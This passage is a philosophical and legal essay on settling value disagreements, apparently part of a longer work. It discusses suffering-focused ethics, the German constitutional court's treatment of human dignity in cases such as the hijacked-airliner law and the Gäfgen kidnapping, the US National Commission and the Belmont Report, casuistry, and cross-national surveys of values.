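Even if these problems have solutions and everyone who puts suffering first can agree on what to do, some people would still care about other things too. When Ajantaival asked the forum why its members rejected views like his, Rob Bensinger, another participant, answered that he cared about things other than suffering, including friendship, good food, adventure and falling in love. He asked whether Ajantaival thought he was mistaken about caring for them or ought to stop, and if he ought to stop, why.

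Ajantaival answered that many of our motives have a history that involves suffering. These motives hold groups together, help people cope with stress, and help them get what they need. But a reply in the thread pointed out that one could tell a similar story about enjoyment or curiosity, and nobody would conclude from it that curiosity is the only thing that matters. The history of a value also doesn't show what it is now. For example, a man who started cooking to save money may now cook because he loves it.

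A related reply is that people who seem to act for other reasons are really avoiding bad feelings. One participant tested this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its users any experiences they liked. Suppose the idea of plugging in makes a woman feel wretched, and this feeling causes her to refuse. It doesn't follow that avoiding the feeling was her reason. She may say that she wants to be a certain kind of person, and that the idea made her wretched because it went against that.

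Even committed believers can find the view hard to live by. One former supporter wrote that he could hardly enjoy anything while he kept thinking it would be better for everyone if he learned to do without it. He decided he would probably reduce more suffering if he stopped believing that only suffering mattered. Ajantaival agreed that, by the theory's own standard, it might be best to reject it in its present form, because people find it easier to pursue goals that don't constantly remind them of extreme suffering. Mill could make a similar point about happiness, since he wanted people to live mostly by secondary principles. But a person who follows this advice comes to care about other things, and can then disagree with Ajantaival about how much those things matter.

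The common currency argument was supposed to show that such people already shared his final value. Without it, he can still tell them that a single value would make conflicts easier to resolve, but that is a reason to wish that everyone had only one, not a reason to think that they do.

Much more modest claims about suffering can persuade people who don't share his view. Suppose Ana wants to preserve the town's farming way of life for its own sake, and Ben tells her that the clinic would save several children from months of agony. She might well give up the irrigation system for the clinic, because she cares about the children too. She only has to believe that their suffering matters more in this case. If Ben adds that the farms only ever mattered as a way to prevent suffering, he gives her no further reason to vote for the clinic, and she may start to wonder what he will ask her to give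 up next.

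## Human dignity in German law: a highest value with a court to apply it

Ajantaival could only hope that other people would come to share his ultimate value, but a constitution applies to everyone in a country, including people who would rank another value higher. Article 1(1) of Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law*, opens with "Human dignity shall be inviolable" and requires every state authority to respect and protect that dignity. When people disagree about what this means, the constitutional court can decide.

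### An untouchable value

The German word for "inviolable" here is *unantastbar*, literally "untouchable". The council that drafted the constitution in 1948 and 1949 wanted to protect dignity from any future government like the Nazis'. Two-thirds majorities in both houses of parliament can amend most of the constitution, but Article 79(3), known as the eternity clause, forbids any amendment that affects the principles of Article 1.

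The drafters could agree on dignity partly because they didn't try to explain it. Theodor Heuss, later West Germany's first president, called it an "uninterpreted thesis" that one person could understand theologically and another philosophically.

In 1958 the constitutional court put dignity at the centre of a value hierarchy. Erich Lüth, a Hamburg official, had called for a boycott of a film by Veit Harlan, who had directed antisemitic propaganda for the Nazis. A civil court ordered Lüth to stop, but the constitutional court ruled in his favour. It held that the basic rights form an "objective order of values" centred on human personality and dignity. Courts must take this order into account even in disputes between private citizens.

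Dignity ranks strictly above the other values in German constitutional law. A statute may limit the right to life, for example by letting the police shoot an armed attacker, but no statute may limit dignity. As with Rawls's priority of liberty, gains in other values are not supposed to make up for a violation of dignity.

Judges therefore need to know what counts as a violation. In 1956 the legal scholar Günter Dürig, drawing on Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, proposed that the state violates a person's dignity when it degrades him to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. The court adopted this "object formula", but admitted in 1970 that it can offer only general guidance, because the law often treats people as objects. The 1970 case was about secret wiretaps, whose targets might never learn of them and could not challenge them in court. Five judges found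 no violation of dignity, while three used the formula to argue that there was one.

### A hijacked airliner

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a small aircraft and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank in Frankfurt, but he landed and gave himself up. After this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, parliament passed the Aviation Security Act. From January 2005, the defence minister could order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them. Six people challenged the law because it allowed the state to kill the victims of a crime.

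Both sides could appeal to Article 1, since the state has to respect the passengers' dignity and protect the people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court sided with the passengers in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. People on a hijacked plane can't escape or influence what happens to them. If the state shoots the plane down, it kills them "as a means to save others" and treats them as objects, just as the hijackers do.

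The judges considered five arguments for the law:

- **The passengers consented by boarding.** The judges called this a preposterous fiction.
- **The passengers will die anyway.** A life has the same protection however short it will be, and people on the ground can rarely be sure that nobody on board can be saved.
- **The passengers have become part of the weapon.** The judges answered that this argument itself treats people as parts of a thing.
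- **Citizens must sacrifice themselves if that is the only way to save the state.** The judges left open whether such a duty exists, because the law was not about attacks that could destroy the state.
- **The state must protect the people on the ground.** The judges agreed, but held that it may use only means that the constitution allows.

The judges also relied on evidence from a pilots' association that fighter pilots can learn very little about what is happening inside another aircraft, so the minister would usually have to decide on suspicion. This is a good practical argument against the law, but it shouldn't be necessary if dignity is absolute, because killing the passengers would then be wrong even if the minister knew exactly what was happening on board.

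The state may shoot down a plane carrying only hijackers, because holding people responsible for what they have chosen to do treats them as subjects rather than objects. The hijackers can also save themselves by turning the plane away. Since their dignity was not at stake, the judges could weigh their right to life against the lives on the ground in the ordinary way.

The court struck down the whole power anyway, including its use against hijackers alone, because the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons in this kind of emergency. In 2012 the full court relaxed this restriction for catastrophic situations but kept the ban on killing passengers.

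Dignity yielded a definite verdict on the passengers, but that verdict depended on the judges taking Article 1 to be mainly about what the state itself must not do. Suppose hijackers are flying 200 passengers towards a stadium with 5,000 people in it. If the highest aim were instead that as few people as possible be treated as objects, the air force should shoot the plane down, because the hijackers are about to treat all 5,200 that way. The judges' reading makes the aim relative to the state, much as a person's aim of not coercing anyone is relative to that person. All citizens can still share the aim, since they all want the same state to keep the same rule.

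The judges also had to read "means" broadly. Police who torture a suspect need him for their plan to work, but the air force doesn't need the passengers and would much rather shoot down an empty plane, so their deaths look more like a side effect. One could reasonably argue that deciding who will die treats those people as objects when they have done nothing and have no say, but people can accept Dürig's formula without accepting that view.

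Many Germans seem unconvinced by the constitutional court's reasoning. Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror* (2015) is about the trial of a pilot who shot down an airliner with 164 people on board to save 70,000 in a stadium. When German television showed a film of it in 2016, about 87 percent of the viewers who voted acquitted him. These voters were self-selected, and they were judging the pilot's guilt, which the constitutional court had left open. Still, the result suggests that citizens can accept the court's ruling without finding its reasons persuasive.

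### The kidnapper and the child

The kidnapping that led to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010) also set one person's dignity against another's. On 27 September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student in Frankfurt, lured an eleven-year-old boy into his flat, suffocated him and demanded a million euros from his parents. Police watched Gäfgen collect the ransom and arrested him later that day. He led them to believe that other kidnappers were holding the boy.

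The next morning Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain and, if necessary, to have it inflicted. Daschner's department heads had repeatedly objected and suggested confronting Gäfgen with the boy's family instead. The officer told Gäfgen that a specialist was on his way by helicopter. After about ten minutes, Gäfgen revealed where he had hidden the body. Daschner wrote in a note for the police file that he had only wanted to save the child's life.

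Some German scholars had already defended torture in such cases. Winfried Brugger, a law professor in Heidelberg, argued that when the state can protect a victim's dignity only by violating the attacker's, it should side with the victim. The question is controversial well beyond Germany, as Ast notes in *The Gäfgen Judgment of the European Court of Human Rights*.

A Frankfurt court rejected this defence in December 2004 and convicted both policemen. It held that the protection of dignity is absolute and allows no exceptions or balancing of interests. To reach that verdict, the judges had to put the duty to *respect* dignity before the duty to *protect* it, although Article 1 states both duties in one sentence without ranking them.

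A good argument supports their ranking. The state can always refrain from torturing anyone, so its duties not to torture never conflict with each other. Duties to protect can conflict, because the police may be able to rescue only one of two children. If both kinds of duty were absolute, the state would sometimes have to do the impossible. But this argument shows only that the duty to protect can't be absolute. Someone who shares Brugger's view could accept that and still deny that the duty to respect is absolute.

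Dignity didn't settle what should happen after the violation, and there the judges did weigh interests.

| Question | How the German judges approached it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| May police threaten a suspect with pain to save a child? | No weighing | No |
| May the trial court use what he said under threat? | A statute excludes it | No |
| May it use the body and other evidence found as a result? | Weighed the threat against the murder | Yes |
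| How severely should the policemen be punished? | Weighed their motives, stress and careers against their planning and the risk to the murder case | Suspended fines |

Gäfgen confessed again at his trial and received a life sentence. The policemen had to pay their fines of €3,600 and €10,800 only if they offended again. Daschner later became chief of another police authority.

The judges in Strasbourg apply the European Convention on Human Rights rather than German law, but the Convention's ban on inhuman treatment is also absolute. They agreed that the threat was wrong even if it might have saved a life. By eleven votes to six, they held that Germany had violated the ban and had not adequately remedied the violation, partly because the fines were "almost token". By the same margin, they held that Gäfgen's trial had been fair because his conviction was based on his new confession. The right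 to a fair trial is not absolute, so they could consider whether the evidence had affected the outcome. In 2011 a Frankfurt court awarded him €3,000 in compensation.

### Dignity before birth

In the abortion cases, people disagreed about who has dignity as well as what it requires. In 1974 the West German parliament made abortion legal in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy if the woman had received counselling. The constitutional court struck down the law in 1975, holding that all human life has dignity, whether or not it is aware of that dignity, so the state has to protect an embryo even against its mother.

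The judges accepted that the pregnant woman has rights too, including the right to develop her personality freely. They wrote that both sets of interests had to be seen in relation to dignity, and that the life of the unborn generally came first. They allowed abortion only in special cases, such as rape or a serious danger to the woman's health. Two judges published a dissent, arguing that basic rights exist to protect citizens from the state and that using them as a reason to punish women reversed that purpose.

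The question came back after reunification, because East Germany had since 1972 allowed abortion on request in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy. A new law for the whole country made early abortions "not unlawful" if the woman had received counselling. In 1993 the court struck down this part of the law and again held that the unborn have dignity, but it now allowed parliament to protect them through counselling instead of punishment. Under the 1995 law, if the woman has received counselling, an abortion in the first twelve weeks is unlawful but not a crime.

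The wording of Article 1 didn't change between 1975 and 1993, and the court still held that dignity begins before birth. Yet women who could have been prosecuted under the 1975 ruling could have an abortion without punishment under the 1993 ruling. The court had changed its view of how the state may protect unborn life, which can't be worked out from the word "dignity". Opponents of abortion thought the compromise still gave the unborn too little protection, and supporters objected that women were still acting unlawfully.

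The abortion rulings are also hard to reconcile with the airliner case. If deliberately killing innocent passengers violates their dignity no matter how many lives it saves, and an embryo has the same dignity, then it seems abortion should be forbidden even to save the mother. The court has never accepted this. It can reply that a state allowing an abortion doesn't itself kill anyone, and that pregnancy is unique because one life depends on another's body. But both replies make what dignity requires depend on the circumstances, and it's hard to see how that differs from weighing.

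### Can dignity be weighed?

Robert Alexy, a legal philosopher, argued in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985) that judges weigh dignity more often than they admit. He thinks Article 1 contains both a principle, which judges weigh against other principles, and a rule, which they may never break. Nothing overrides the rule, because judges have already weighed competing interests in deciding what it forbids.

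One of Alexy's examples is life imprisonment. The court held in 1977 that a prisoner serving life must keep a real chance of regaining his freedom. But it added that keeping him in prison doesn't violate his dignity if he is still dangerous. Alexy takes this to mean that public safety can outweigh the prisoner's dignity. An absolutist would say that locking up a dangerous man doesn't treat him as a mere object in the first place.

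Both descriptions fit this case, and they differ mainly in what they allow in extreme ones. If judges weigh dignity, they could allow an airliner to be shot down when enough people on the ground are at risk, whereas if dignity is absolute, they could not allow it for any number. The airliner and kidnapping judgments support the absolutists, because the judges found violations without first asking how many lives were at stake. Alexy's account fits the prison and abortion judgments better, because the judges there considered other people's interests before deciding what dignity requires.

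The dispute became public in 2003, when Matthias Herdegen rewrote Dürig's entry on Article 1 in a leading commentary on the constitution. Herdegen kept a core of dignity that nobody may weigh against other interests. Outside that core, he thought that whether a treatment violates dignity depends on circumstances such as its purpose, and that protection before birth could vary with the stage of development. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a former constitutional judge who had taken part in the 1993 ruling, replied in a newspaper article titled "Human dignity *was* inviolable". He objected that Herdegen had turned the moral foundation of the constitution into an ordinary legal provision that lawyers could adjust.

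Böckenförde was right that if an act's purpose helps determine whether it violates dignity, a purpose such as saving a life can strongly affect the answer. A policeman could then threaten a kidnapper and claim that he had not violated the man's dignity. But absolutists have to draw a boundary too, and the object formula alone doesn't explain why imprisonment for life can respect dignity while ten minutes of threats can't. Giving one value strict priority moves much of the disagreement into the definition of a violation, much as Rawls's priority of liberty led to arguments over what counts as restricting a liberty.

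### A dispute over a judge

In July 2025 the Social Democrats (SPD) nominated Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, a professor of public law at Potsdam, for a seat on the constitutional court. She had questioned whether dignity applies before birth. *Deutschland*, on the Christian news site Jesus.ch, quotes her as calling it a "biologistic-naturalistic fallacy" to think that dignity applies wherever human life exists. She wrote this in a volume honouring her doctoral supervisor, Horst Dreier. Dreier had been a candidate for the court in 2008, until Christian Democrats opposed him over his views on torture and stem cell research.

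The Bundesverband Lebensrecht, an umbrella group of fifteen anti-abortion organisations, urged members of parliament to reject Brosius-Gersdorf. It claimed she believed that dignity could be weighed and that it applied only from birth. She replied that she had been pointing out a dilemma. If the unborn have the same dignity as people who have been born, and nobody may weigh dignity against anything, then abortion must be illegal even when the pregnancy endangers the woman's life. Since hardly anyone accepts this, she argued, either judges can weigh dignity or it doesn't apply in the same way before birth.

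This argument is strong because it starts from claims that many of her critics accept. They could reject it by denying that every abortion violates the embryo's dignity, as the court in effect does. But they would then have to explain which abortions do violate it, and people who disagree about abortion would disagree about that too.

Some of the criticism had little to do with her argument. In *Offener Brief an die Unionsfraktion*, an open letter to Christian Democrats in parliament, the civil liberties group Humanistische Union said it was false that she wanted to legalise abortion up to birth. A nominee needs a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag, the lower house. According to Frymark's *Germany* (2025), Christian Democratic leaders tried to persuade their own members to support her but met strong resistance, and the Bundestag postponed the vote planned for 11 July. In *Stellungnahme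 zur Causa „Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf“* (2025), published on Verfassungsblog, more than 300 legal scholars protested against her treatment. She withdrew in August, and in September the Bundestag elected another SPD nominee, Sigrid Emmenegger.

Everyone in this dispute accepted that human dignity is inviolable, but they disagreed about what it means. Judges decide that, so the fight was over who would become a judge. In *Besetzung von Richterstellen am Bundesverfassungsgericht* (2026), an entry in parliament's lobbying register, the Bundesverband Lebensrecht argues that only judges who fully uphold the foundations of the constitution should sit on the court. It lists the status of unborn children, which Brosius-Gersdorf had questioned, among those foundations.

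### What the text settles and what the court settles

Some verdicts follow from Article 1 on any serious reading. A law that allowed slavery, for example, would violate human dignity whether dignity comes from God or from human reason. But the text doesn't settle whether an embryo has dignity, or whether the air force may shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people in a stadium. In those cases the judges chose between readings that informed people can defend, and their decisions legally bind parliament, the government and all other courts.

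Defenders of the German system can reply that a shared text limits the arguments people can use even before a judge rules. Nobody could defend the Aviation Security Act by claiming that the passengers mattered less than other people. In Strasbourg, the German government conceded that the threat against Gäfgen had been a violation and didn't try to justify it. Many Germans sympathised with Daschner, so the text and the rulings built on it excluded a popular argument that a vaguer aim, such as "the good of the nation", would have allowed in court.

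But the arguments that remain can still lead to opposite verdicts, and the people who lose need a reason to accept the result. A woman who thinks the air force should be allowed to save the stadium may disagree with the judges about dignity and still accept the ruling, because she respects the court and wants it to protect her in other cases.

The eternity clause makes this harder for her, because parliament can't amend the principles of Article 1. If she disliked a ruling about taxes or elections, she could campaign to amend the constitution. But as long as the court holds that the principles of Article 1 protect the passengers, no majority can overrule it. She has to persuade the judges to change their reading, or the Bundestag to elect judges who agree with her.

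## A US ethics commission that agreed on cases and not on principles

In the 1970s, a commission of eleven Americans had to work out what researchers may do to human beings. Germany's constitutional court can end a dispute about dignity because its rulings bind the losing side, but the commission had no such power, and its members shared no highest value. According to two people who were there, the members agreed about almost every kind of research but disagreed about the reasons.

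Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research in July 1974. Two years earlier, newspapers had revealed that the US Public Health Service had observed 399 poor black men in Alabama with syphilis for forty years without treating them. Five of the commissioners were scientists. The others included lawyers, as well as Dorothy Height of the National Council of Negro Women and Albert Jonsen, an ethicist who was then a Roman Catholic priest.

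In *Albert Jonsen*, an interview the US Office for Human Research Protections recorded in 2004, Jonsen recalled that the commissioners produced fifteen long reports. Congress wanted the first, on research with human fetuses, within months. Others dealt with children, prisoners, people in mental institutions, psychosurgery, and institutional review boards, the local committees that approve research. Most of the recommendations became federal regulations.

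The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, a consultant to the Commission, recalls in *Equity and Principles* (1982) that the commissioners came close to agreement in almost every case, though many onlookers had expected them to disagree. They managed this as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with easier ones. When they explained their reasons, however, Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones, and "apparently, they could not agree why they agreed about it".

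Toulmin concluded that the commissioners' judgments didn't depend on the principles. They were surer about what consent a study of five-year-olds needed than about any general principle that was supposed to justify it. He came to think people cite principles mainly to connect a moral judgment with the rest of what they believe. If he is right, people can settle some conflicts without appealing to a highest value.

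### Research on children

In *Research Involving Children* (1977), for example, the commissioners defined minimal risk as the risk of harm that healthy children normally meet in daily life or at a routine check-up. This definition covers blood samples and most psychological tests. They sorted research into four kinds, all of which normally require permission from parents and agreement from children aged seven or older.

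| Kind of research | Main condition | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | The study is sound and protects privacy | Unanimous |
| Higher risk, may help the child directly | The likely benefit justifies the risk and compares well with other treatments | Unanimous |
| Higher risk, no direct help to the child | The risk is only slightly above minimal, the procedure resembles what the child already goes through, and the knowledge is vital for understanding the child's own condition | 9 to 2 |
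| Other research on a serious problem affecting children | A national board and the responsible cabinet secretary approve it | Unanimous |

The commissioners disagreed only about the third kind. Suppose researchers want extra spinal fluid from children with leukaemia, to learn why the disease comes back. These children have spinal taps anyway, but the extra sample won't help them. Nine commissioners would have allowed the study if a review board judged the added risk to be minor. They pointed out that parents already let their children ski and play contact sports, which carry more than minimal risk for doubtful benefit.

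Robert Cooke, a physician, objected that infants can't volunteer. He also complained that his colleagues had given no example of a "minor" increase in risk, so review boards would interpret the term differently. The government adopted the "minor increase" category in 1983, and a survey of 188 review board chairs, published by Seema Shah and colleagues in 2004, showed that he was right about the boards. When asked about an allergy skin test, 23 percent of the chairs called the risk minimal, 43 percent called it a minor increase, and 27 percent called it more than a minor increase. Whether a child could take part would have depended on which board reviewed the study.

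Robert Turtle, a lawyer, thought the rule was unjust because it let researchers expose sick children to risks they could not normally impose on healthy ones, adding to the burdens of children who already had more than their share. The chairman, Kenneth Ryan, answered that nobody can study a childhood disease in children who don't have it. This addresses Turtle's fear that researchers would use sick children where healthy ones would do, but not his claim that children who are already ill should face less additional risk than others.

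The record doesn't quite match Toulmin's memory. The nine members of the majority gave their reasons in two joint statements, and two members signed both. Neither statement is especially Catholic or humanist. Both rely on the Commission's three principles of beneficence, respect for persons and justice, but in one they are considerations to balance, and in the other they are conditions that all research must meet. Turtle argued against the majority from the same principle of justice. So the commissioners shared some fairly general principles, and their only formal split was over a kind of case.

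Some of the unanimity also came from bargaining. Turtle wrote that his colleagues had made changes to address nearly all of his many reservations. For example, they made a child's refusal binding in most studies, and they wanted Congress to have time to act before researchers began the most exceptional studies.

Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, distinguishes overlapping consensus from compromise. In an overlapping consensus, a term he takes from Rawls, people reach the same conclusion from different outlooks. In a compromise, they support a position for the sake of agreement while still believing another would be better. Benjamin cites the Commission as an example of overlapping consensus, but Turtle's account suggests it also involved a fair amount of compromise.

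### Reasoning from clear cases

Jonsen and Toulmin drew on their experience to develop a theory of moral reasoning in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Casuistry means reasoning from cases. It got a bad name in the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal accused Jesuit confessors of using it to excuse almost anything, and Jonsen and Toulmin wanted to restore its reputation.

A casuist starts with examples of right and wrong that "even a small child 'knows at a glance'". In research on children, nearly everyone would accept a study in which researchers only watch them play, and reject one in which researchers give a healthy child a deadly disease. The casuist then compares a harder case, such as the spinal tap, with the clear ones. The spinal tap is like the acceptable study because its risk is small and familiar, and like the unacceptable one because the child gets nothing from it. The further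 a case is from the clear examples, the less confident the casuist should be in the verdict.

It is hard to know which resemblances between cases matter. The majority compared the spinal tap to skiing. Turtle replied that healthy children ski too, so the comparison gave no reason to treat sick children differently. Everyone involved knew the relevant facts about skiing, but to decide whether Turtle's point was good, they needed a more general idea, such as that people who already carry heavy burdens shouldn't have to carry more. In *Getting Down to Cases*, the philosopher John Arras finds a similar problem in working out which cases are morally significant. He also doubts that casuistry can deal with cases that have no determinate answer.

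Casuists can accept much of this. The idea about burdens is a maxim, and traditional casuists used maxims all the time. It isn't an ultimate value, and people may be less confident in it than in the verdicts it helps to explain. But when two maxims conflict, as they did for the spinal tap, casuistry gives no more guidance than a list of unranked principles would.

### Agreeing on an outcome without a theory

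The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, a set of lectures from the mid-1990s, described a wider range of such cases. He calls them incompletely theorised agreements. People accept an outcome, or a rule of middling generality, without agreeing on the theory that would justify it. Sunstein opens with a passage in which Mill observes that people who differ in their ultimate standard often agree about secondary ends. (Mill still thought they needed a first principle when those ends conflicted.)

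One of Sunstein's examples is the commission that wrote sentencing guidelines for US federal courts in the 1980s. Its members could not agree whether punishment should give criminals what they deserve or deter other people from crime. They gave up trying to settle this and instead adjusted the average sentences that judges had handed down in the past. Ana and Ben could similarly agree to clean up a polluted well without the council having to ask their reasons, though Ana might be thinking of the cattle and Ben of the children.

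People can also agree on an abstract value while disagreeing about what it requires. The Germans who argued over Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf agreed on human dignity in this way. Sunstein thinks that such agreements are useful for writing constitutions, but that judges deciding particular cases usually do better to stay close to the facts.

He argues that this is easier on the people who lose. If a court rules against a farmer on narrow grounds, it does not tell her that her religion or her view of the good life is false. She can expect to win other cases, and she can go on living with neighbours who think differently. This partly meets the fourth test, because it gives her a reason to put up with the verdict, though not to think it correct.

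Low-level agreement can also preserve an injustice. If judges had been sentencing poor defendants more harshly, guidelines based on past averages would repeat the mistake, and nobody would notice it without asking what punishment is for. Sunstein accepts that people sometimes need to move up to more general arguments. The philosopher of law Ronald Dworkin thought they must always be prepared to, because a lawyer can challenge a settled rule by showing that it conflicts with a principle the judge accepts elsewhere. Sunstein replies that judges are busy and disagree about fundamental questions, and that they would make more mistakes if they tried to answer them. This is a good reason for caution in a court with a hundred cases waiting, but a weaker one for a commission with four years to deliberate.

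### The principles in the Belmont Report

Congress had also told the commissioners to identify the basic principles behind ethical research. They spent four days on this in February 1976 at Belmont House in Maryland, a year and a half before they finished their report on children, so the principles were not an afterthought. In *The Belmont Report*, which they completed in 1978, they settled on these:

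- **Respect for persons:** let people decide for themselves, and protect those who can't.
- **Beneficence:** do no harm, and make the benefits as large and the risks as small as possible.
- **Justice:** share the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

The commissioners warned that these principles "cannot always be applied so as to resolve beyond dispute particular ethical problems". Even one principle can support conflicting demands. Respect for persons seems to require that prisoners be free to volunteer for research, but also that they be protected from prison pressures that may lead them to volunteer when they otherwise wouldn't. On the kind of children's research that had divided them, the commissioners only described both sides and called it a difficult problem.

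The commissioners did not rank the principles either. In *The Birth of the Belmont Report*, his testimony to a later ethics commission, Jonsen said that a careful reader would still find respect for persons dominant. But he said that he and his colleagues had believed in principles and worked as casuists, citing their recommendations on children and prisoners, which were less rigid than the principles alone would suggest.

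Tom Beauchamp was the staff philosopher who wrote most of the Belmont Report, according to *An Interview with Tom Beauchamp, Early Bioethics Innovator* (Galt, 2016). He later agreed with Jonsen and Toulmin that the commissioners often reached agreement through cases and could never have agreed on one ethical theory. But he said the transcripts show them moving constantly between cases and principles, and that all of them, including Jonsen, firmly supported the principles. Beauchamp's account is probably the most accurate. It fits the report on children, in which both sides argued from the same principles and neither could win the argument with them.

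Beauchamp had a similar experience with James Childress, a religious ethicist who had written a paper for the Commission. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), they defended four principles. They had split "do no harm" off from beneficence and made respect for autonomy a principle of its own. Beauchamp leaned towards a utilitarian theory of moral rules, while Childress thought some acts are wrong for reasons other than their consequences, but they found that they could defend the same principles. None of the four automatically overrides the others. Beauchamp and Childress therefore agreed on principles more general than judgments about particular cases but less general than any ultimate value.

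Such middle-level principles are easy to share, and they do rule things out. Nobody who accepts them could defend the syphilis study in Alabama. But when they conflict, people have to make them more specific or weigh them against each other, and two doctors may do this differently. After Jonsen testified, Childress asked him which principle should have priority when they conflict. Jonsen had already said he wanted a national board to interpret the principles, as the Supreme Court interprets the Constitution. The Commission had recommended such a board, but by then it existed only on paper.

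### Why the commissioners may have agreed

Toulmin's lecture suggests a reason to be careful about generalising from the Commission. He describes how priests in early Rome judged disputes without citing rules or even reasons. People trusted them because Rome was then a small town whose citizens had similar ideas about fairness. Once the city had grown and acquired an empire, it needed more judges, and the judges needed rules. The commissioners were also a small group. Nine of the eleven worked in universities, medical schools or hospitals, and none was a child, a prisoner or a patient in an institution. They held public hearings and invited minority groups to a national conference, but their confidence about particular cases may still have come partly from assumptions shared by American professionals of the 1970s.

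The commissioners also had a motive to agree. Benjamin quotes Morris Abram, who chaired a later presidential ethics commission, and the lawyer Susan Wolf, who argue that an advisory body can only persuade, and that it can't persuade unless its members are close to unanimous. Abram's commission dropped the claim that Americans have a right to health care and instead wrote that society has an obligation to provide access to it. Critics thought this covered up a disagreement about justice that the public needed to hear.

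Committee members do not always agree on cases. Benjamin describes a hospital committee that tried to write a policy on blood transfusions for Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse them on religious grounds. Its members could not agree about pregnant patients. Some thought a pregnant woman had the same right to refuse as anyone else, and some doctors regarded the fetus as a second patient. After two years they gave up, listed the competing principles, and left each decision to the patient and her doctor. They agreed on which principles were relevant but not on the case, the reverse of what Toulmin saw.

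New kinds of cases also cause trouble. The commissioners had mostly thought about protecting people from research. A few years later, AIDS patients demanded to join trials of unproven drugs because they had no other hope. The older cases were a poor guide because people had rarely complained about being left out of a study. Jonsen didn't think the demand required a new principle, but he thought people would have to reconsider how personal autonomy relates to social justice.

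Unlike Ana and Ben, the commissioners also had little to gain or lose from the result, since they were deciding what researchers could do to other people's children. Ana may be able to agree about cases in a distant town and still find it harder to agree about this one, because her own farm needs the water.

### Do people in different countries share the same values?

Eleven Americans are a very small sample, but psychologists have asked far more people what they value. In the best-known survey, designed by Shalom Schwartz, people rate several dozen items as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz groups the items into ten broad values. In 2001 he and Anat Bardi compared results from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 countries, schoolteachers in 56 and students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism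 (concern for all people and for nature) usually ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83 percent of the samples, the ranking of the values correlated at 0.80 or more with the average ranking across countries.

That is striking agreement, but it leaves room for disputes that matter. If one country's ranking of ten values matches the average except that the first and fifth are swapped, the rank correlation is still 0.81. The rankings are also averages for whole groups, so they don't show whether two particular citizens rank their values alike.

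In a 2019 paper, Paul Hanel, Gregory Maio and Antony Manstead used data from 86,272 people to compare groups defined by country, religion, age, sex, income and education on 22 measures, including values, moral attitudes and trust. On average, the answers of any two groups overlapped by more than 90 percent. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a 90 percent overlap means that the groups' averages are about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. Most of the variation is therefore among people in the same group.

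In an earlier study, from 2018, Hanel and colleagues examined what people have in mind when they endorse a value. They asked 630 students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom for concrete examples of behaviour that expresses various values. The typical examples differed between countries and varied a great deal within each one. In a second study, 677 participants could usually match examples to the right values, even when the examples came from another country. So participants understood the values in similar ways but thought of different examples first. This difference is weaker than a moral disagreement. A student who thinks of recycling when she hears "protecting the environment" need not object to someone who thinks of saving water, unless they have to choose which to fund.

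More recent work shows less agreement on specific questions. In 2024, Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev reported on surveys of 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. National values had diverged, most of all on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries had moved away from the rest. This doesn't contradict Schwartz and Bardi, because the surveys covered more specific matters, such as whether homosexuality is justifiable. Two countries could both place benevolence near the top throughout and still come to differ more on that question.

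People could rank their values identically and still want different things. Schwartz defines benevolence, the value that people most consistently put first, as concern for the welfare of those they are in frequent contact with. Benevolence is therefore an agent-relative aim, like the two kings' wish for Milan, and a survey that records only how highly people rate it can't detect conflicts between their aims.
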